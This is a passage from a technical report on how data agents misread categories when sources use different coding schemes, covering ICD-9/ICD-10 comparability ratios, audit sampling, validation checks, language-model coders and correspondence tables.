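How strongly the hospital figure of 51.9% shows that misread categories matter depends on how one treats synonyms. An agent that searches for warfarin and misses Coumadin sorts patients wrongly because of a name, but both names refer to the same drug, so a drug dictionary would solve the problem. The ministry's agent would need more than a dictionary, because both schemes use the word "exporter" but define it differently.

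The Data Agent Benchmark has few cases where databases use the same name for different categories. It usually splits one dataset into several databases, so a category tends to keep the same definition throughout. A score of 94.67% therefore shows that a system can match columns that have different names, but not that it can tell when a shared name covers different categories.

The benchmark's scoring would also miss some misreadings. When the answer is a list, the program checks that every correct item appears but does not penalise extra ones. An agent that returned all 700 qualifying exporters along with the 240 that don't qualify would get full marks.

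## Coding the same records twice to measure disagreement

The most direct way to find out how many records an agent would misread is to code the same records under both schemes and compare the results. Statistical offices do this when they revise a classification, and call it double coding, dual coding or bridge coding.

### The American study of 1996 deaths

To measure the effect of the American switch to ICD-10 in 1999, the National Center for Health Statistics took the 1996 death certificates, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. Because the wording on each certificate stayed the same, any change in a death's category had to come from the new scheme or the way the agency applied it.

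Software did most of the second coding. One program coded every condition on the certificate, and another applied the selection rules to choose the underlying cause. The programs rejected about a fifth of the records, which then had to be coded by hand. The first results, which Anderson and colleagues published in 2001, therefore consisted almost entirely of records the software could handle, and covered 1,852,671 of 2,314,690 deaths. *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File*, by Miniño and Anderson, reports that the final file has 2,318,212 records and that only 0.9% lack a usable ICD-10 code. For those records, the agency had either lost the input files or received a corrected cause of death too late.

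The statisticians also had to group the codes the same way under both classifications. The agency's old list of causes combined accidents with the adverse effects of medical care, while the new list separates them, so comparing the two published categories would have shown a drop in accidents that was partly due to the change of lists. Anderson and colleagues avoided this by working out which ICD-9 codes belonged under each heading of the new list.

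The main result for each cause is its comparability ratio:

C = deaths in the category under ICD-10 ÷ deaths in the category under ICD-9

Multiplying an old count by C estimates what it would have been under the new scheme. The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 30.7%. C for this category is 0.6982, which adjusts the 1998 figure to 64,144, so the real fall was about 0.7%. Canada carried out a similar study on its 1999 deaths, and Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada* (2005) advises researchers to adjust older counts in the same way.

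### What a ratio near 1 can hide

A comparability ratio measures only the net change in a category's deaths. Anderson and colleagues warn that a ratio of exactly 1 does not show that the revision left a category unchanged, because equal numbers of deaths may have moved in and out. Measuring both flows requires the counts for individual records. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* (Richardson, 2006) gives these counts for 130 causes, using the 2,296,922 deaths with both codes.

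| | Pneumonia | Malnutrition |
|---|---|---|
| In the category under both revisions | 55,687 | 2,492 |
| Under ICD-9 only | 26,615 | 1,015 |
| Under ICD-10 only | 1,485 | 1,043 |
| ICD-9 total | 82,302 | 3,507 |
| ICD-10 total | 57,172 | 3,535 |
| Comparability ratio | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| Share of ICD-9 deaths that leave | 32% | 29% |

Of the deaths that move into or out of the pneumonia category between ICD-9 and ICD-10, almost all move out, mostly because of one coding rule. Under both revisions, if the condition a coder first selects is a direct consequence of another condition on the certificate, the coder selects the other condition instead. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did.

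Suppose a man is injured in a fall and dies two months later. The doctor enters pneumonia in the main part of the death certificate and the fall in the part for other contributing conditions. An ICD-9 coder selects pneumonia as the underlying cause of death, because ICD-9 treats an injury as the cause of pneumonia only if it happened less than four weeks before death. An ICD-10 coder selects the fall. The ICD-10 rule behind this choice also moved many other deaths from pneumonia to heart disease, stroke, cancer and chronic lung disease.

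The total for malnutrition rose by only 28 deaths, because 1,015 deaths left the category and 1,043 others entered it. Someone who needs only the national total can ignore the revision, but it matters to an agent that retrieves individual records, because 29% of the deaths it finds under the ICD-9 code would belong elsewhere under ICD-10. Pneumonia and malnutrition are about equally unreliable for that agent, although their ratios are very different.

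A ratio for the whole population may not fit a group within it. Miniño and Anderson's cancer ratios by age group range from 0.977 for people aged 25 to 34 to 1.081 for infants, although the infant figure is based on few deaths. The preliminary ratio for all ages was 1.007.

### When one group has more old codes than another

Mixing two schemes can also distort a comparison between groups, a problem Richardson studied in research on workplace hazards. If a factory used a dangerous chemical mainly in its early years, the exposed workers tend to have died earlier, so more of their deaths have ICD-9 codes.

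Richardson treats ICD-10 as the standard and describes ICD-9 by its sensitivity and specificity:

Se = deaths in the category under both revisions ÷ deaths in it under ICD-10

Sp = deaths outside the category under both revisions ÷ deaths outside it under ICD-10

Suppose a share P of a group's deaths have ICD-9 codes and the rest have ICD-10 codes. The sensitivity and specificity for the whole group are then weighted averages, since ICD-10 agrees perfectly with itself:

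Se_P = (1 − P) + Se × P

Sp_P = (1 − P) + Sp × P

If *r* is the group's true risk of dying from the disease, the risk that appears in the data is

*r*′ = Se_P × *r* + (1 − Sp_P) × (1 − *r*)

The first term counts the true cases that the codes catch, and the second counts other deaths they wrongly include. Dividing *r*′ for the exposed group by *r*′ for the unexposed group gives the apparent relative risk. The bias factor is the apparent relative risk divided by the true one.

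For deaths from renal failure, ICD-9 coding has a sensitivity of 0.721 and a specificity of almost 1, measured against ICD-10. ICD-9 coding missed many of these deaths because end-stage renal disease was in a different category. Suppose the true risk is 10% for exposed workers and 5% for unexposed workers, a relative risk of 2. If all the exposed workers have ICD-9 codes and all the others have ICD-10 codes, the exposed group's risk appears to be 7.2% and the relative risk drops to 1.44, a bias factor of 0.72. If the codes are reversed, the unexposed group's risk appears to be 3.6% and the relative risk rises to about 2.8, a bias factor of 1.39. A harmless chemical could therefore appear to raise the risk of fatal renal failure by 39%.

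At the extremes, the factor is 0.82 if 80% of the exposed group and 20% of the unexposed group have ICD-9 codes, and 1.00 if the shares are equal, because both groups then lose the same proportion of cases. An agent comparing two hospitals should therefore check whether both changed schemes on the same date.

When specificity is very close to 1, Richardson approximates the extreme bias factors as Se and 1/Se, where Se is sensitivity. Richardson considers this close enough for every cause in the table, but it fails for pneumonia, where it gives a misleadingly narrow range of 0.97 to 1.03. ICD-9's specificity for pneumonia is 0.988, so about 1.2% of the 2.2 million deaths from other causes are wrongly coded as pneumonia. That amounts to 26,615 deaths, nearly half as many as the category should contain.

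When two groups both have the national share of pneumonia deaths, the full formula gives a bias factor of 1.44 if only the exposed group has ICD-9 codes and 0.69 if only the unexposed group does. The shortcut is safe only when wrongly included cases are few compared with true ones, and many categories an agent handles are too rare to meet that condition.

For most cancers, Richardson finds the bias small enough to ignore. For causes with poor comparability, the simplest remedy is to recode all the deaths under one revision. Analysing each period separately can also help, but a difference between the periods' results may then be due to something other than the change in coding.

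### Auditing an agent with a sample

Nobody needs to code two million records to check an agent. Take the trade ministry's agent, which picked the 800 firms with code 4 from a register of 10,000 without checking them against the grant's definition of an exporter. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Split the firms into those with code 4 and those without it, and draw a random sample from each group.
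2. Collect the original evidence for each sampled firm, in this case its accounts.
3. Have coders apply the grant's definition to the accounts without seeing the customs code.
4. Count how many firms in each sample meet the definition, and calculate an interval for each group.

The sample size depends on how precise the answer must be. To estimate a share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and with no prior idea of its size, the auditor needs

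*n*₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

This assumes a very large population. With only 800 firms, each one checked is a noticeable part of the whole, so fewer are enough:

*n* = 384 ÷ (1 + 383 ÷ 800) ≈ 260

If the auditor checks 260 firms from each group, a typical result would be:

| Customs code | Firms | Checked | Meet the definition | 95% interval | Implied number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
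| Code 4 | 800 | 260 | 182 (70%) | 65% to 75% | 520 to 600 |
| Other codes | 9,200 | 260 | 4 (1.5%) | 0.6% to 3.9% | 55 to 360 |

The first row shows clearly that the agent's list is unreliable. The second shows that the agent missed some exporters, but the number could be anywhere from 55 to 360. Four firms are too few for a good estimate, and narrowing the interval to half a percentage point either way would mean checking about 1,840 firms. An auditor could save work by sampling more heavily where missed exporters are likely, such as among software companies, and weighting the results to correct for this.

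The usual confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, so auditors who check records in batches and stop when the interval looks narrow enough need a different calculation. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops one.

### What can spoil an audit

The auditor must be able to get the original evidence. Richardson notes that researchers now collect death certificates less often because a national database supplies the cause of death more easily. That database contains codes from whichever revision was in force, so its users may be unable to apply the other revision. Agents usually have only the codes too. The ministry's agent sees code 4 and would need someone to give it access to the accounts.

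Coding errors also matter, especially for rare cases. Suppose the coders misjudge 5% of the firms that meet the definition and 5% of those that don't. They would find that 68% of the firms with code 4 meet the definition, close to the true 70%. Among the other 9,200 firms, they would correctly identify 133 of the 140 exporters but also mark 453 firms that don't qualify. An auditor would then conclude that the agent had missed 586 exporters, about four times the real number. Checking every firm marked as an exporter a second time would remove most of these false positives.

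Errors can also come from software. Anderson and colleagues found that mistakes in their program's decision tables had moved some tuberculosis and hepatitis deaths into the wrong categories. Their preliminary ratio for nutritional deficiencies other than malnutrition was 6.20, based on 98 deaths under ICD-9 and 608 under ICD-10. In Richardson's fuller data, the counts were 171 and 304, a ratio of 1.78. A larger file should not contain fewer deaths in this category under ICD-10, so the agency had probably corrected its coding in the meantime.

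Coders would disagree on some records even if they all used the same scheme. If two coders using the customs rules disagree on 6% of firms, a 6% disagreement between the customs code and the grant's definition is weak evidence that the schemes differ. The auditor can measure this baseline disagreement by having some of the sample coded again under the customs rules, which also reveals clerks' mistakes.

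The sample must also resemble the records the agent will use. The American ratios began to go out of date before ICD-10 took effect. For Alzheimer's disease, the preliminary ratio was 1.55 because ICD-9 had put diagnoses such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" in a separate category. Doctors used these terms more and more after 1996, and although neither scheme had changed, Anderson and colleagues estimated that the 1999 ratio could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. An audit of last year's firms could go out of date in the same way if more of them started selling services abroad.

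### A language model as the second coder

Expert coding is slow, so auditors may want a language model to do it. Recent evidence suggests that models can do much of the coding, but it does not support having them do it alone.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 models with human coders on tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers coded 100 texts per study themselves, using the same instructions as the models. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral-7B, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the humans' average was 0.28, and these models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

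Models also tended to disagree on the texts that divided people, which suggests that the texts or the instructions were often unclear. When researchers rewrote one vague codebook, agreement among people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Two small models got worse with the longer instructions.

These results are a low benchmark, as Nakamura and colleagues partly acknowledge. The coders had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so a professional team would probably agree more often. A larger problem for an audit is that people and models can agree because both rely on the everyday meaning of a word. If the grant defines "exporter" in an unusual way and everyone overlooks the definition, they will mostly agree on wrong answers. This is a real risk because models don't reliably follow a definition that conflicts with the usual meaning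 of a familiar name.

Statistical offices have begun to use models for this purpose. France's statistical institute, Insee, is moving to a new edition of NACE, the European classification of economic activities. Its training data contain 2.7 million business descriptions with old codes. About 25 experts coded some 30,000 of them under the new edition, focusing on those whose old code could map to several new ones. Three language models then coded the same descriptions. Each model was given the old code, the new codes that could replace it, and the official notes on what those codes cover.

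The models' majority vote matched the experts' code in 78.3% of cases. When three experts independently coded the same descriptions, all three chose the same code 62% of the time, and at least two did so 96% of the time. These figures imply that two experts agreed about 73% of the time on average. If those descriptions were typical, the models matched the reference codes about as well as one expert matches another.

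Insee's method is less suitable for an audit, because showing the model the old code makes the second coding depend on the first. In about 10% of cases the right new code was not among the options, mostly because the old code was wrong. When Insee searched for candidate codes without using the old code, one model's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 65.3%. An auditor who hides the old code to keep the two codings independent may see a similar drop in accuracy. The models' stated confidence did not help find the errors, because right and wrong answers had similar scores.

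Using several models offers only limited protection, since different models often make the same mistakes, as *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference* notes. The danger is greatest when the second coder is the same model that runs the agent. Both might read "exporter" in the ordinary sense, and the audit would find no disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending the texts on which models disagree to human reviewers. This is a good way to find unclear rules, but to find errors that all the models share, people have to check a random sample that includes cases where the models agree.

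Such a sample can also correct the models' totals. Suppose a model reads the accounts of all 10,000 firms and finds 760 exporters. Experts check a random tenth of the firms and discover that the model wrongly included 15 and missed 9. Each checked firm stands for ten, so the corrected estimate is

760 − (10 × 15) + (10 × 9) = 700

The 95% interval is about ±90 firms, compared with about ±150 if the auditor used only the experts' 1,000 answers. This method is the simplest form of design-based supervised learning. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), it remains valid however biased the model is, as long as the auditor knows each record's chance of being checked and no record's chance is zero. A better model makes the interval narrower. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) points out that the interval can still be too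 wide to be useful when the human sample is small.

The correction assumes that the experts are right. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes this assumption. In its design, ordinary coders label a random sample and an expert labels some of the same cases. The expert can concentrate on cases where the coders disagree, but must also review some where they agree, because two coders can make the same mistake. In the paper's experiments, using both sets of labels reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's alone, as long as the ordinary coders' labels contained useful information.

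Some cases will remain unclear even to an expert. Nakamura and colleagues recommend counting them first as outside the category and then as inside it. If 175 of the 260 sampled firms clearly qualify and another 20 could go either way, the share is between 67% and 75%, before allowing for sampling error. The ministry could narrow that range by clarifying the grant's definition, but not by checking more firms.

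## Warning signs that can be checked without double coding

An agent that lacks the original evidence needed for double coding can still run several easier checks on the coded file and its documentation. The easiest is to compare two names, and the most demanding takes some of the user's time.

### Scheme, edition and keeper

An agent can start with the metadata, which should give the coding scheme, its edition and the institution that maintains it. If the metadata lists ICD-9 and the agent's codebook is for ICD-10, the agent can spot the mismatch before reading any records.

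Many statistical organisations exchange data in a standard format called SDMX. Its guidelines for code lists, SDMX (2025), require every list to have an id, a version number and a maintenance agency. An example in *Versioning Of Structural Metadata Artefacts* combines all three in the string "SDMX:CL_TIME_PER_COLLECT(1.11)". If a code's meaning changes, the list needs a new major version, whereas adding a code requires only a minor one. An agent that sees a move from 1.11 to 2.0 therefore knows that a familiar code may have a new meaning. A version number of 1.0 is weaker evidence, because it is the default and may mean only that nobody chose a number.

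XKOS, a vocabulary for publishing classifications on the web, has looser requirements. The DDI Alliance's *XKOS Best Practices* requires only the short name, the full English name and the publication date, and recommends the keeper and the dates of validity. Each revised explanatory note should have its own version number and start date, so an agent that checks the notes can find changes that the edition number does not show.

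A table often has no metadata, for example when someone has exported it as a plain spreadsheet. Even correct metadata don't show whether the coders followed the scheme.

### Codes outside the list

Once the agent knows the scheme, it can compare every value in a column with the official list. *Rules from SDMX* describes software that does this with a one-line rule, for example that every value in an activity column must be on Eurostat's list of activities. A value that isn't on the list may come from another edition of the scheme, a local addition or a typing mistake.

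A code can also exist but be of the wrong kind. *Transforming and evaluating the UK Biobank to the OMOP Common Data Model* describes converting that cohort's records to a shared medical format. Of 3,417 automatic checks, 18 failed, nine of them because of mistakes in linking codes by hand. For example, some entries in a column for units were not units.

A validity check cannot flag a code that has different meanings in two schemes, such as V22 in the two revisions of the ICD. Nor can it flag a code whose meaning has changed within one scheme. The country code CS stood for Czechoslovakia until 1993 and for Serbia and Montenegro from 2003. SDMX calls this change extremely difficult to handle because many systems still hold Czechoslovak data.

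According to *SleuthBench* (2026), missing values often have ordinary-looking codes that the metadata do not identify, a problem known as disguised missing data. For example, a 99 in an age column may be an age or a clerk's code for "unknown". SDMX reserves separate codes for unknown values (_U), non-response (_N) and questions that do not apply (_Z), which removes the doubt if publishers use them.

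An agent can apply the same check to its own filters. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks an agent's database queries before running them. Suppose an agent filters on the country "United States". If the software has already listed every value in the column and found only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the query and returns those two values. If it has read only part of the column, it lets the query through, because "United States" may be in the rest.

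On 1,054 tasks, this system gave 289 wrong answers that looked normal, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own work. But errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% of delivered answers, while faulty transformations, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% to 3.7%. Most misread categories are probably errors of scope or selection.

### Unexpected shares

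If the agent knows roughly how common a category should be, it can compare the expected and observed shares. Suppose a category normally covers 10% of records but covers 14% of a new file of 1,000. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

*z* = (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4.2

Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one file in 40,000, if the records are a random sample and the 10% is exact. If the 10% also came from a sample of 1,000, the gap would be only about 2.8 standard errors.

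The result does not show whether cases have increased, the file covers different people, or the institution has widened the category. A file can also pass the check when many of its records have moved in and out of the category, as the malnutrition deaths did.

In a very large file, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. With a million records, a rise from 10% to 10.1% is 3.3 standard errors, so an agent also needs to set a minimum difference and ignore anything smaller.

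### Contradictions between fields

Statistical offices have long used rules about which values can occur together. *Data Validation* (van der Loo and de Jonge, 2020) gives the example that a man cannot be pregnant. It defines a validation rule as a statement that some possible datasets satisfy and others do not, and ranks rules by the variety of information they need. A limit on age needs one value, the pregnancy rule needs two variables for the same person, and a comparison with last year's figures needs data from two points in time.

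Such a rule can reveal a mismatch that the other checks miss. In this invented hospital file, the hospital and the agent's codebook use the two codes for sex in opposite ways:

| Code | Hospital's meaning | Agent's reading | Patients | With a pregnancy record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | Male | 5,050 | 198 |
| 2 | Male | Female | 4,950 | 2 |

If the agent expects equal numbers of men and women, the difference between the two counts is one standard error. The file would also pass two checks that *Validation levels* (Morente-Oria, 2025) lists for European statistics: that each code is in the dictionary for sex, and that women make up half the total, give or take 10%. But under the agent's reading, 198 of the 200 patients with a pregnancy record are men.

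Ordinary mistakes could not explain so many contradictions. *Navigating electronic health record accuracy by examination of sex incongruent conditions* reports them at rates of only about 1% to 3% for the worst-affected conditions in All of Us, an American research cohort. Some of those records may be correct, for example if the patient is transgender.

If only one of ten equally large hospitals had swapped the codes, about 11% of the pregnancy records in the combined file would be contradictory. The agent should break the result down by hospital, which would show one hospital at 99% and the other nine at about 1%.

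A contradiction between two fields does not show which one is wrong. Curtis, Inglesby and colleagues (2026), in *Pregnancy-related clinical codes in unlikely populations in primary care*, found that Britain's official list of pregnancy codes for the COVID-19 pandemic picked out some elderly men. The main cause was the code "knee presentation", which refers to the position of a fetus but lacks the word "fetal" in its description. Staff had presumably chosen it for patients with knee problems. An agent that changed these patients' recorded sex to resolve the contradiction would have made the data worse.

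Checking whether related numbers agree can reveal a wrong measurement unit. In *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma*, researchers required the counts of four types of white blood cell to add up to between 85% and 115% of the total count. Sixteen records failed, and in eight of them someone had entered percentages instead of counts.

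An implausible value can look like a unit mismatch but have another cause. *From fragmentation to federation* reports an average weight of 132.8 kg among patients in Uganda. That would be a plausible 60 kg if the weights had been recorded in pounds, but the organisation that supplied the records uses only kilograms, so the researchers attributed the figure to entry errors.

Agents do not apply such rules reliably, even when told to look for faults. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into up to 10% of the rows in clean tables and warned the models about five kinds of fault. When it could run code, o4-mini answered every question correctly on the clean tables, but scored 54.7% on tables with placeholder values such as 9999 and 41.1% on tables whose fields contradicted each other. The models tested are now old, and a swap that affects a whole column should be easier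 to find than errors in a few rows.

### Separating a new definition from a new population

Tests for distribution shift compare two sets of records across many fields at once. In one common version, a program learns to tell old records from new ones. If it does better than chance on records left out of its training, the two sets differ. The cause could be a change in the population or in what a field means. If the only change were to the definition of one category, a test that excluded that field would find nothing, because only the codes in that field would have changed.

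Label-shift estimation makes the narrower assumption that a category may become more or less common, but the other fields keep the same distribution within each category. If *y* is the category and *x* is the other fields, *p*(*y*) can change while *p*(*x*|*y*) stays fixed.

Suppose a predictor uses the other fields to guess whether a record belongs to the category. It flags 80% of the records that belong and 10% of those that don't. If the category's true share is π, the predictor flags a share

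*q* = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (*q* − 0.1) ÷ 0.7

Last year, with a true share of 10%, it flagged 17% of records. If it flags 19.8% this year, the estimated share is 14%.

Now suppose the population stays the same but the institution widens the category, so that 14% of records receive the code. The predictor uses only the other fields, so it still flags 17% of records, and the estimate stays at 10%. That is still correct for the old category, but it is too low for the new one because the formula relies on the predictor flagging 80% of the category's members. The predictor no longer does so, since the wider category includes records with different features.

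This failure is useful if the agent also has the new codes. If the estimate rises to 14% along with the recorded share, that suggests more cases, while an estimate that stays near 10% suggests a wider definition. With 1,000 records, however, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a four-point gap is only moderate evidence. With 10,000 records, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points.

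The features of a category can also change while its definition stays the same. Lasko and colleagues point out that a disease may consist of several subtypes, some easier to predict than others. If the mix of subtypes changes, the estimate will be inaccurate.

### Whether agents ask

An agent can also ask the user if it detects that something is unclear. In *ABISS*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models, a set of databases and a simulated user. Some questions were ambiguous, including some where the documentation defined the same concept in two incompatible ways.

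The models judged about half of the ambiguous questions to be answerable as they stood. In those cases they asked for clarification 15% of the time, compared with 80% when the researchers told them what kind of ambiguity the question contained. On one of the two datasets, models that knew the kind of ambiguity were right 20.3% of the time when they had to answer immediately, 64.6% when they could ask, and 72.4% when they received the intended meaning in advance.

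Comparing the answers of several models would not reveal many of these mistakes. On questions where at least five models leaned towards an interpretation, 94% of those models leaned towards the same one.

Running one model several times on the same task may help more, because disagreement between the runs is a warning. o4-mini attempted each of Lee and colleagues' hospital tasks five times. Where users only added conditions, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in about 39% of tasks, so the disagreement would have been a warning. Where users changed their goal, it failed all five times on about a third of the tasks, and repeated runs may not reveal a problem in those cases.

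Newer models still stop asking clarifying questions too early. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 questions with an average of 3.6 ambiguities each. On average, the model asked about 2.6 of those ambiguities per question. When told to plan its clarifying questions first, it planned 4.1 but asked only 3.3, often because a few answers had made it confident enough to go ahead without asking the rest.

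Requiring the agent to ask ten questions instead of two raised accuracy from 64.9% to 88.9%, but about half the questions were about minor points or things the user could not answer. It was more efficient to have a program block the final query until the agent had asked or deliberately dropped every planned question. This raised the share of ambiguities covered from 80.8% with planning alone to 87.5%.

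In both experiments, the simulated user could resolve the ambiguities. But when an agent misreads a category, the user's question may be clear, and the user may not know what the source's codes mean either. These experiments don't test whether an agent notices that a familiar label comes from another institution's scheme. Earlier evidence is not encouraging, because models were about as confident with the wrong definition as with the right one, and GPT-4 did not consistently refuse false definitions.

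### False alarms, misses and first encounters

An agent that checks many categories has to decide how large a gap between observed and expected shares it should investigate. If it flags every gap above two standard errors in a table of 100 unchanged categories, it will raise about five false alarms. A threshold of three standard errors would produce only about one false alarm in every four such tables, but it would miss more real changes. If a category's share rises from 10% to 12%, the gap in a sample of 1,000 records will exceed the lower threshold slightly more than half the time and the higher one about a fifth of the time.

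False alarms can outnumber real ones even with a fairly good check. Suppose 20 columns out of 1,000 have a mismatch, and a check finds 14 of them but also flags 5% of the other 980. The agent then has 63 alarms, of which 49 are false. That many false alarms is acceptable if each one only makes the agent read a codebook entry, but probably not if each one interrupts the user. Before an action that is hard to undo, such as cancelling a voter's registration, many interruptions may be worthwhile.

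An agent that uses a source only once has no earlier category shares to compare with the current ones and no predictor trained on older records. It can still read the metadata, check the codes against a published list, test how the file's columns relate to each other and look for figures from other sources. The trade ministry's agent would find that code 4 is valid and that 8% of the 10,000 firms have it. If the statistical office reported that 7% of firms earn at least a tenth of their revenue abroad, the gap would be about 3.9 standard errors. If the register had a column for foreign revenue, the agent could apply the grant's definition directly.

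If the agent had neither source of information, its only warning would be the name of the keeper in the metadata. It would then have to read the customs definition of "exporter" and compare it with the grant's.

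## Correspondence tables and what conversion loses

An agent that has found a mismatch between two schemes still has to convert the data, usually with a correspondence table. The table does not always determine which category a record belongs in, so the agent can misplace many records even if every link in the table is correct.

### Four kinds of link

To build such a table, statisticians compare the names and explanatory notes in the two schemes, starting with the most detailed categories. The FAO and UN Statistics Division's *Guidelines on International Classifications for Agricultural Statistics* (2015) distinguish four kinds of link. (FAO is the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.)

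| Link | Example | Converting a total | Converting one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Apples move from 01351 to 01341 in the UN's product classification | Copy it | Change the code |
| Many-to-one | FAO's old codes for okra (0430) and other vegetables (0463) both become 01239 | Add the old totals | Change the code and lose the distinction |
| One-to-many | ICD-9's 065.8, mosquito-borne haemorrhagic fever, becomes A91 (dengue) or A92.0 (chikungunya) | Split it by conversion weights | The old code is not enough |
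| Many-to-many | ISIC's old 0111 splits among three new codes, one of which, 0113, also takes in part of the old 0112 | Split the old totals, then add the parts | The old code is not enough |

The fever example comes from *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping* (Purja Pun, Basilakis and colleagues, 2026). The two new codes together cover the range of the old one, but that doesn't mean each patient had both diseases. An agent that copied every 065.8 patient into both categories would count each of them twice.

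Some old codes have far more than two possible successors. ICD-9's 995.29, for an unspecified adverse effect of "other" drugs and biological substances, maps to over a hundred ICD-10 codes, as Shi, Li and Cai (2018) note in *Spherical Regression under Mismatch Corruption with Application to Automated Knowledge Translation*. The American edition of ICD-10 separates these reactions by type of drug, which the old code does not record. An agent would have to find the drug in the prescriptions or the doctor's notes.

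Partial links are easy to miss when a code stays in use. The 2028 edition of the Harmonized System for traded goods moves electric toothbrushes from 8509.80 to a new code, 8509.50, but keeps 8509.80 with a narrower meaning. It also keeps 0708.90 but adds immature soya beans, which used to be in 1201.90. The World Customs Organization's *Correlation Tables HS 2022* mark a partial link by putting "ex" before the old code. An agent that joined the two editions on the code alone would match 8509.80 and 0708.90 across them and miss both changes.

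When two schemes classify different things, such as products and industries, statisticians must also decide how to relate them. They usually link each product to the industry that makes it, but for a study of imports they might link it to the industry that uses it. An agent therefore needs to know which relationship a table describes as well as which schemes it connects.

### Converting totals

With conversion weights, the total for a receiving category *t* is

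N_t = Σ_s w_st N_s

N_s is the number of cases in source category *s*, and w_st is the share of those cases that belong in *t*. The sum runs over every source category that contributes cases to *t*. If the receiving scheme has a category for every case, the shares for each source category add up to 1.

FAO and the UN Statistics Division give an example with wheat. In a year with figures under both schemes, a country produced 2 million tons of wheat, of which 1.2 million were durum and 800,000 were other kinds, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Applying these weights to an earlier year's harvest of 1.8 million tons gives estimates of 1.08 million tons of durum and 720,000 of other wheat. This assumes the shares were the same in both years, so the estimates tend to get worse the further back they go.

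The best weights come from double coding, which means coding the same cases under both schemes. If nobody has done this, statisticians may estimate the weights from other data or expert knowledge, or assume equal shares.

Weights also depend on the direction of conversion. In the American study of 1996 deaths, the deaths that counted as pneumonia under both revisions made up 68% of the ICD-9 category but 97% of the ICD-10 category. The World Customs Organization can mechanically reverse its new-to-old table to produce the old-to-new one because the table contains only links. An agent that reversed a table of weights in the same way would get the wrong totals.

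The weights must also match what the agent is measuring. Suppose an old category, "printing and design", contains 700 printing firms and 300 design firms. If the agent is counting firms, the weight for printing is 0.7. If it is measuring turnover, and the average printing firm turns over 4 million and the average design firm 1 million, printing accounts for about 90% of the total and its weight should be about 0.9.

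Weights from a small sample are also imprecise. If statisticians had double-coded only 100 of these firms and found 70 printers, the 95% interval for the weight would be about 0.61 to 0.79. The converted total of 700 could then be off by 90 in either direction. For a code like 995.29, which has over a hundred possible successors, most weights would be based on only a few cases unless the sample were very large.

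### Good totals and wrong records

Weights that convert totals well may be of little use for single records. For the same 1,000 invented firms, the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give exactly the right totals in the reference population, but they don't show which firms are printers. If the agent needs one code per firm and has only the old code, its best guess is "printing" every time. That guess is right for 70% of the firms, but it gives a total of 1,000 printers and no designers.

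Now suppose the agent applies the table to a new population, in which 400 of the 1,000 firms are printers and 600 are designers. The old weights still give 700 printers and 300 designers, which is 300 too many printers and 300 too few designers. Always choosing "printing" is now right for only 40% of the firms.

Another field in the records, such as firm size, may help. Suppose that in both populations, 80% of larger firms and 30% of smaller ones are printers, but the reference population has 800 larger firms and 200 smaller ones, while the new population has 200 larger and 800 smaller. The agent can then use a separate set of weights for each size.

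| Method | Reference: printers and designers | Reference: records right | New: printers and designers | New: records right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 700 and 300 | – | 400 and 600 | – |
| Old weights | 700 and 300 | – | 700 and 300 | – |
| Always "printing" | 1,000 and 0 | 70% | 1,000 and 0 | 40% |
| Random choice, 70% "printing" | About 700 and 300 | 58% | About 700 and 300 | 46% |
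| Weights by size | 700 and 300 | – | 400 and 600 | – |
| Likelier category by size | 800 and 200 | 78% | 200 and 800 | 72% |

Weights by firm size give the right totals in both populations because only the mix of sizes has changed. They would give the wrong totals if larger firms had also moved from printing to design. Even when the weights work, assigning each firm to its likelier category gives worse totals than applying them. Assigning firms at random gets the reference totals about right but misplaces 42% of the firms.

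Statisticians face the same conflict when they fill in missing survey data. The model that best estimates a population total is not necessarily the one that best predicts individual cases, as Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*. An agent should therefore choose its method according to the task. Weights are suitable for charting the number of printers, but not for deciding which firms receive a letter.

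### Chaining through a third scheme

If no table links two schemes directly, an agent may be able to go through a third. Let u_ap be the share of source category *a* that belongs in intermediate category *p*, and v_pb the share of *p* that belongs in receiving category *b*. The chained weight is

w_ab = Σ_p u_ap v_pb

With the weights arranged as matrices, this is the product W = UV.

The exact formula uses the share of cases that go to *b* among those that came from *a* and passed through *p*. The matrix product instead uses the share among all cases in *p*. It therefore assumes that once the intermediate category is known, the original category gives no further information about the final one. This independence assumption often fails because the original scheme may draw a distinction that the intermediate scheme lacks.

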